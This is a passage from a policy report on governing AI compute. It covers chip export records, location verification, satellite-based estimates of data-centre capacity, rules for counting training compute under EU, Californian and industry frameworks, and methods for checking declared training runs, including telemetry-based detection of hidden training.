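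To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the exporter must obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. Katten's lawyers say that if the data centre refuses to supply this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the matter before shipping. Computing capacity also counts under the rule if a company in an unrestricted country uses it to train models for a Chinese firm. A data centre that later starts renting out restricted amounts of computing needs permission then, even if the original sale was lawful.

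Exporters and data-centre operators hold most of these files and must be able to produce them. The checks also concern the tenant's nationality, so an American or British company that rents 50,000 chips in Norway passes, and nobody has to record what it does with them. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign rental itself. That bill is also about Chinese access, so it would not necessarily produce a list of tenants and their training runs.

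### Checking where a chip is

A sales record can be out of date a week after delivery, because chips are easy to move. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method for locating them. Modern GPUs can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds, five in each direction, means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

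If a chip replies quickly enough to a server in Kuala Lumpur, it is not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is well over 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested, and someone would have to check the chip's location in person. Engineers have already demonstrated this method on H100s.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location check for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed periodic on-site audits, periodic certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or signals from a landmark server. These checks differ in the strength of the evidence they produce. A certificate is the company's own declaration, an audit verifies the chips' location on the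 day of the visit, and signals allow a cross-check as often as the server sends them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed the package.

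The industry's main objection has been that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unfeasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could comply. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company has not confirmed it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that the signal method was also the cheapest of the permitted options.

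Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the objection. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to install Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. The software currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is perhaps 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, based on the January 2026 estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents.

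A location check records where a chip is and keeps that entry in the register current. It doesn't show who is renting the chip or what job it is running. The bill also wouldn't let anyone switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

### Power permits and satellite images

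Most of what the public knows about large American sites comes from evidence about their electricity and cooling. A data centre usually needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Operators often buy enough backup to run the whole site, so the total capacity helps estimate the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this is increasingly untrue of the largest AI data centres, where backup capacity can be much smaller than peak power. Permit files may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

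Satellite images show what the company has built. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need large cooling units on the roof or beside the buildings. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computing equipment. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the available power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server and the network.

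Epoch AI uses a model to estimate a data centre's cooling capacity from its cooling equipment. For a building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, the model predicts 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the water flow in a permit. Epoch AI's analysts have obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the prediction was nearly exact in both. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be twice or half the prediction, although the analysts have seen no error that large in practice. Where they had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, predictions fell between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They had used some of those figures to tune the model, so it is probably less accurate than this range suggests. They judge that four out of five of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4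 of the true value.

For Omaha, a factor of 1.4 means a range of about 170 to 330 megawatts. If the number of chips varies in proportion, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 10 to 21 days. An official could work with that range, but not knowing whether Google had used the site for training at all would be a much bigger problem.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is impossible for a building of that size. Comparing several independent sources helps. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the analysts had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth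 with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. This makes the work hard for others to repeat exactly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a similar model but sells it privately.

The number of chips in a data centre can't be calculated from its power alone. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the H100 at 700 watts and the newer, faster B200 at 1,000 watts. Seventy megawatts could therefore supply 100,000 H100s or 70,000 B200s, before allowing for other equipment. Both chips may also draw less than their rated power in use.

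Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total very well. That interval implies that 21 to 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is at sites missing from the database.

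Many of those are probably data centres below 100 megawatts, which get less press. They are small by the industry's current standards, but at Omaha's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 84,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in five weeks. Some larger buildings are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

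### Where the records are thinnest

A register can lose track of chips that change hands after the first sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into Malaysia or another third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them to China. The quantities range from a handful to 10,000 at a time. Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The original sales record would still place the smuggled chips in the third country, so a register would count too many chips there and too few in China.

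People disagree about how common chip smuggling is. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Nvidia said in October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Both claims could be true, because an amount that hardly changes China's total may still be enough for one company's training run.

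The government of an importing country may know little about who is buying chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers. He has also acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad.

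The government wants operators to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much electricity they use, where their sites are and who their largest customers are. The data-centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027. The disclosures would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Even an honest disclosure could therefore leave out part of a site's computing power.

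When foreign clients rent computing power, a register can miss who is using the chips even if every chip stays where it should. Many Malaysian data-centre operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some offer only colocation, which means they provide the building, power and cooling while the client brings its own machines. The analyst Royce Tan told a Malaysian newspaper that these operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, since a client can rent it out again. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep many of their rental deals secret, so Epoch AI often cannot tell which AI company uses a given site, or how much of it.

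Chinese-made chips do not appear in American sales records, but the buildings that hold them are still visible in satellite images. Epoch AI used its methods to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips. The estimate was 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese sites are somewhat harder to recognise, because the electrical substation is often under a roof. State-owned computing centres are probably even harder to identify, because analysts tend to find a site through company announcements, news stories or other databases before they buy images of it, and a military or intelligence agency has good reason to keep its machines out of all three.

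## How to count the computation in a training run

A register of chips can only put an upper bound on what a company could have trained. In a run report, the developer claims to have used a specific number of operations to train a specific model. Engineers calculate that number by multiplying either the size of the model by the amount of data it processed, or the speed of the chips by the time they spent on the job. An official with the right inputs can easily repeat both calculations. Deciding which work to include in the total is harder, because existing rules differ on what counts.

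### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the chips first carry out a forward pass, in which they combine the token with the model's parameters to produce a prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The chips then carry out a backward pass to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about 4 operations per parameter: 2 to carry the error back through the layers of the model, and 2 to work out the parameter's own share of it. The chips adjust the parameters only once per large batch of tokens, so that step adds almost nothing. Altogether, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

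training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter per token.

Meta published the figures needed to count the computation for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports the same total. The run used nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a little over a third of the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

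The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives several anonymous examples. One developer had 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion. An official who used the size of the dataset would get a total 164 times too small. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to computation. In the annex's other examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations, while training one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer used eleven times as many tokens.

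For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation should include only the parameters that are active for each token. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the chips do no work on the rest. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses active parameters for this reason when it estimates the compute behind a range of open models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens. The correct total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. Anyone who used all 600 billion parameters would get 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the developer had failed to notify the Commission.

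The formula also leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons a model makes between each token and the others in the same passage. *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of models efficiently, gives 9.46 × 10²³ for a Llama model with the same numbers of parameters and tokens. The second figure is 31 per cent higher, probably because it includes those comparisons.

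The omission matters more for longer passages. Under the guidelines, developers can ignore it if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Practically every language model meets that condition, even for passages of a million tokens, since a twelfth of a million is only about 83,000. But the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite applies the condition to the model's dimension, which is how many numbers represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a dimension of 16,384. For that model, the comparisons take as much computation as everything the formula counts when passages reach roughly 200,000 tokens, so developers who train on very long documents should count them.

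### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The model-based count is 3.8 × 10²⁵, or about 35 per cent of that peak. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, puts this share at 20 to 60 per cent for most language models. According to the same study, the run used 16,384 chips, so it would have taken about 78 days if all of them worked throughout.

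An official who had the chip-hours but not the size of the model could use the full utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent and get a total between 2.2 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. All of that range lies above the European threshold and below the American one, so she could still say which duties applied.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, suggests a cruder version in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed with no allowance for utilisation. This would put Llama 3.1 405B at 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold. Because this method overstates the count, the Forum treats it as a way for firms to narrow down which models need a more careful calculation.

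Counting operations from chip time is useful for models that the simple formula does not fit. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 A100 chip-hours to train. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the training run used just over 10²³ operations, the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. At 40 per cent, the total would be about 8.6 × 10²², which is below the threshold.

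Assumed utilisation can produce much larger errors. Another of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, which appears to be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission again assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. *UberWeb* multiplies 6 by Llama 3.2 1B's 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens and gets 5.4 × 10²², which is a twelfth as much and falls on the other side of the 10²³ line. If both the hours and the tokens are right, the chips used only about 4 per cent of their peak capacity for the operations in the formula. Meta used the outputs of larger Llama models to train this one, so some of the hours may have gone on work that the formula leaves out.

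Developers can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, but this is difficult when one chip does several jobs. In reinforcement learning, for example, the same chips may generate answers with 8-bit numbers and then train on them with 16-bit numbers, for which their peak speed is half as high. According to Erben and colleagues, engineers cannot currently measure utilisation separately for two programs that share a chip. Developers also have no chip-hour figures for work done on other companies' machines. A developer that buys training examples generated by another company's model has to estimate the computation from the price or from a guess at the model's size.

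### What agreement between the two counts confirms

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, each with one based on the model and one on the hardware, and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 0.8 × 10²⁶ and the other 1.12 × 10²⁶, the geometric mean is 0.95 × 10²⁶, which puts the model just below the American threshold even though the second estimate is above it.

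The comparison can expose an impossible figure. If Meta had claimed the same model and the same tokens but only 5 million H100-hours, the chips would have needed to run at more than twice their peak speed. If it had reported 300 million hours, utilisation would have been about 3.5 per cent, and an official would reasonably ask what else the chips were used for.

A close match between the two counts can also be worthless as a check, because engineers often calculate utilisation from the model formula. They multiply the tokens processed per second by 6 and by the number of parameters, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. If a developer puts that percentage into the hardware method, the chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 times the parameters times the tokens, so the two counts agree automatically. The 35 per cent for Llama can't serve as a check either, because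 it comes from dividing the model-based count by the peak. For an independent comparison, an official would need to know how the developer measured utilisation, and preferably see counts taken from the chips themselves.

Even an independent match would show only that the figures Meta supplied for parameters, tokens and chip-hours are consistent with each other. The figures also cover only a single pre-training run, so two methods can agree on its size while both leave out everything the developer did before and after it.

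### Which work belongs in the total

For the European threshold of 10²⁵, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from exceptions listed in the guidelines. For the lower threshold of 10²³, they should count only computation that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. A single model can therefore have two correct totals. The guidelines are not binding law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

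California's SB 53 is much shorter on this subject. It counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but leaves most other questions open. New York and Illinois follow it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a relatively narrow count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend a very broad one in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* because they think the Forum's version would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

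#### Generated answers and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the developer trains it on. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the developer trains on every answer, writing accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 spent on training, or more than three-quarters of the total.

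The training step can be an even smaller share of the computation, as in Erben and colleagues' example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, because the program searched through many possible continuations. Training on that move took about 10¹¹ operations. A developer who counted only the training step would report less than 0.2 per cent of the computation.

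The guidelines avoid this by counting the computation used to generate training examples, including those the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. SB 53 includes the computing "for" reinforcement learning, which presumably covers generating the samples as well as training on them.

Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data for pre-training, such as textbook passages or solved mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues would leave the computation used to generate this data out of the count, since a developer can reuse the data for other models just as it reuses text written by people. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts. The Commission follows the recital and counts this computation unless the data is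 publicly accessible, in which case a developer may not be able to tell it from other text on the web.

The computation used to generate synthetic data is awkward to count. A developer may generate a large dataset, use a fifth of it in one model and save the rest for another, and the guidelines don't specify how to divide the computation between them. But leaving it out seems worse, because a developer could then do much of the work of producing a capable model outside the count, and the final training run would look deceptively small.

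#### Teachers and discarded runs

In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Scaling with Collapse* lists three totals for Google's Gemma 3 12B, depending on what is counted. The model's own training took 1.34 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding the teacher's forward passes, which produce the outputs the smaller model imitates, brings the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴. Adding the teacher's own training brings it to 5.80 × 10²⁴, more than four times the original figure. This last increase matches the table's entry for the larger Gemma 3 27B.

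The guidelines explicitly exclude the training of the teacher. They probably include its forward passes, which contribute to the smaller model's capabilities. If so, the middle figure is the European one. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That sum left out the training of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

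Their objection to the $6 million figure is fair, but their own rule also has a problem in this example. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so including each model's training in the other's total would count some of the same operations twice. Regulators could handle that by asking for a company's total and how it was divided between models, but it is much harder to handle in a single figure for one model.

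The rules differ most on discarded runs. The Forum excludes them because nothing from an abandoned version goes into the final model. The guidelines exclude computation that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments. Casper and colleagues count discarded runs because developers often train several versions and release the best, so the discarded versions were part of the process that led to the released one.

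The Commission's position is a little inconsistent. It counts the computation used to generate 90 rejected text samples because the developer needed them to find the best 10. A developer who trains ten complete models and releases the best needed the other nine for much the same reason, yet the Commission doesn't seem to count the computation used to train them. The practical reason to leave out discarded runs is that companies share experiments between projects. An experiment from 2024 may have influenced five models or none, and Casper and colleagues concede that some cases will stay ambiguous.

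If a developer averages the parameters of several versions instead of choosing one, the guidelines count the computation for all of them. The same applies when a developer combines finished models into a new one, so a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models of 10²⁵ operations each would total 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component model, here 10²⁵, arguing that combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests. They admit that developers could exploit this rule to hide computation.

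#### Repeated and low-precision arithmetic

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Developers often delete some of these results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8 instead of 6. A run with 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula would have 1.07 × 10²⁶ if the developer counted every operation the chips performed.

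The Commission and the Forum exclude these repeated operations because they save memory and don't improve the model. Casper and colleagues object to the exclusion and would count all the work the hardware carries out. The narrower rule seems better here. Under the broader one, two developers could train identical models, and the one with less memory per chip would have to report a third more computation. Including the computation used for research or synthetic data at least counts work that affects the result.

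Nobody adjusts the total for number precision, although 8-bit operations take fewer computing resources than 16-bit ones. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, and Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, higher precision makes a model only marginally better. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", but the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained mainly with integers could have a much larger total under SB 53 than under the EU rules.

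An experimental design called BitNet replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would count as 2.7 × 10²⁴. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the amount of energy saved. The chips still perform the additions, so a much smaller reduction would be appropriate under rules that count all operations equally.

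#### Safety work

Casper and colleagues would exempt from the count work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies have no reason to skimp on it. Companies would have to justify the exemption in an itemised report that auditors could check. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects. The Commission excludes tests, including red-teaming, but counts any training that changes the parameters, whatever its purpose.

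In the short term, this dispute may matter less than it seems. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B to make Tülu, and one stage of the fine-tuning taught the model to prefer better answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of Meta's original run.

#### Someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, some 25,000 times the compute used in that stage of Tülu's training. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission expects few companies to reach either limit at present.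 A company that reaches one has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

SB 53 is less clear. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 4 × 10²⁵. The definition of a frontier model includes both the original run and later modifications, so the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ and the model appears to qualify. But a frontier developer is defined by the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company used 10²⁶. On that reading, the model is above the threshold but neither company has a frontier developer's duties. Under the European test, the second company would be responsible because it added 44 per cent of the original amount.

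Casper and colleagues would not count the computation behind models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, partly because the amount may be unknown. They suggest still counting it for anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave its earlier training out of the count.

#### The rules compared

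"Not stated" means that the rule leaves the developer to decide. The European column describes the count for the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Item | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, unless it only reduces risk |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
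| Training a teacher model | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, unless it is an open model from someone else |
| Discarded runs | No | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Repeated operations | No | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Number precision | No adjustment | No adjustment; includes integers | No adjustment | Not stated |
| Someone else's model | Separate one-third test | Unclear | All of it, if combined and trained further | Exempt if open and free |
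| Error allowance | 30 per cent | Not stated | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent | Reasonable, documented estimates |

### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, 3 × 10²⁵ on generating private synthetic data and 4 × 10²⁵ on runs it later discards. The cumulative total depends on which of these the developer counts.

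| Work included | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | No |
| And reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | No |
| And synthetic data | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| And discarded runs | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Researchers' usual estimates would give the lowest total, Casper and colleagues would give the highest, and the Commission's rules would give 1.2 × 10²⁶. All four totals are far above the European threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission.

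In California the answer depends on whether generating data is part of training. SB 53 names pre-training and reinforcement learning, which add up to 0.9 × 10²⁶, so a developer could argue in good faith that its model is below the threshold. An official could reply that the list of what the count "shall include" isn't exhaustive. The developer's reading is probably easier to defend, since the ordinary meaning of "trained using" doesn't obviously extend to generating the training data, but whether the act's duties apply would then depend on how those two words are interpreted.

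Errors in measurement add to the uncertainty. The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, given to two significant figures with an explanation of the method. If the developer in this example reports 0.9 × 10²⁶ and the true figure is 30 per cent higher, the true figure is 1.17 × 10²⁶. At the European threshold, a developer whose estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ could have a true total above the threshold. That developer can follow the guidance on accuracy and still fail to notify the Commission of a model that it should have notified.

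The counting rule matters little for the very largest models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Even with half of those operations left out, these models would still be well above 10²⁶. The rule does matter for developers some distance behind, and there may be many of them. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months.

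An itemised form would avoid much of the difficulty. If the developer listed the four amounts separately, the official could apply whichever rule the law required and recalculate the total if the rule changed. Companies' figures would also become comparable. Casper and colleagues propose something close to this, modelled on financial accounts. The extra work should be modest for a company that already tracks what it spends on each activity. Competitors would learn more from the breakdown than from a single total, however, so the form would probably have to be confidential.

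### Where a run begins and ends

The counting methods rely on a training run having a start and a finish. This was roughly true when a developer pre-trained a model for a few months, fine-tuned it briefly and released it. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute for post-training, and say they probably would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. Developers also keep training models after release and issue the results as new versions, sometimes under the same name.

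The Commission deals with this by defining a model broadly, to include the large pre-training run and everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, even after release. The total can therefore only rise. Suppose a provider releases a model at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then issues three updates of 10²⁴ each. The last update takes the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the provider must notify the Commission about a model that customers may have been using for a year.

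This reading doesn't fit the Act perfectly. The recital on cumulative compute refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", which suggests that counting stops at release. The guidelines nonetheless tell providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. A provider could argue that updates to a released model don't count. But each new version has its own deployment, and all the compute used before that deployment could reasonably count towards the version's total. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

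Totals are also harder to count when a developer makes several versions of one model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses 3 × 10²⁵ more on a version for programming and another 3 × 10²⁵ on a version for conversation. The developer has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but each version's total is only 0.9 × 10²⁶. If the developer later merges the two, the combined model's total should be 1.2 × 10²⁶, with the shared base counted once. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that when several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. That would reduce paperwork, but officials would see less of how the model was developing.

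A duty to notify beforehand works best when pre-training accounts for most of the computation, because developers budget for that stage in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will exceed the threshold, though they base this on limited public information. The estimate that the guidelines require before that run must also cover the later stages.

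Providers can't estimate those nearly as well. Managers may extend reinforcement learning if the early rounds go well, so a provider may honestly expect to finish at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then decide to continue. On the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier example, at 40 per cent utilisation, the 2 × 10²⁴ operations left before the 10²⁵ threshold would take about 14 hours. The provider then has up to two weeks to notify the Commission, and the additional training could finish long before that deadline.

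California has less of a timing problem because its transparency report is due when the developer releases the model, and by then the developer can add up the computation it used. But a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" enough computing power. That intention can change during training, and an official would need internal planning documents to establish what the company intended and when.

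Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit the chips, when training is complete and when the model is final. That would catch a total that grew during development, but a model in continual training may never become final. For such a model, it would make more sense to ask for the running total at regular intervals. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 came close to this.

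## How to check whether a declared run is true and complete

Suppose a developer declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations. The official checking the declaration has to find out whether the run was that size and whether the developer carried out another large run without declaring it. She can check the size from records of that one job. To rule out an undeclared run, she needs an account of everything else the developer's chips did, including any chips she doesn't know about.

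The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier examples performs about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation, so the declared run takes up about a month. If the developer produces convincing records for all but 10 per cent of the year's capacity, the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations are enough for a second run above the American states' threshold. To rule out a second run at the European threshold of 10²⁵, the official would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's capacity.

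Much of the research on this problem builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which sets out a design for verifying rules on large training runs. In that design, a developer proves which runs it carried out as part of showing that it carried out no forbidden ones. A determined developer may be able to conceal work from any of the checks below, but some would make that much harder than others.

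### Bills, chip-hours and electricity

The weakest check compares the declaration with records that companies already keep, such as invoices. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes in some of its estimates, renting the chips would cost roughly $46 million to $93 million. An invoice for $10 million would contradict a declaration of that many hours.

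An electricity meter allows a similar comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. That is nearly twice the chip's rated power, presumably because the figure includes the rest of the server. At that rate, the Llama run would have used about 40 gigawatt-hours.

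Records that cloud companies and utilities routinely produce can show that a declared run was too large for the hardware that supposedly carried it out. They can also reveal a lot of chip time that the developer hasn't explained. But neither kind of record distinguishes training from serving customers, and no regulator appears to have compared them with a declared training run.

### Recognising training without reading it

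A cloud company can learn more than the number of hours without looking at its customers' code or data. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a way to find training jobs from network traffic alone. Chips in the same training job exchange data only with each other, so an algorithm can sort chips into jobs by linking every pair that communicated during about a minute of traffic. The method is meant for diagnosing performance problems on commercial platforms, where customers presumably have no reason to hide their jobs.

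An official could use the number of chips in each group to estimate the largest run it could have completed. For example, 20,000 H100s working together for sixty days could complete about 4 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. But large models also need several machines working together to answer customers' questions, so she would want other evidence that the group was training.

Power use provides some evidence of training, because training uses more energy than inference on the same amount of text. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine built-in readings from Nvidia GPUs, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs. The runs covered nine GPU models, from laptop cards to data-centre chips. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It mistook about 3 per cent of other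 work for training, so a provider with 10,000 other jobs might have to investigate 300 false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training. In the hardest cases, the person disguising it had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and the new version had not been trained on that disguise. Detection then fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. It stayed above 99 per cent on machines with several GPUs, which are more relevant to large runs, but the biggest machine they tested had eight GPUs and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

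A cloud company can take these readings from its own machines, and a customer who controls only the software running on them can't easily falsify the results. But if the company operating the machines is under suspicion, it controls the software that reports the readings, so an official could rely on them only if the chips were protected against tampering.

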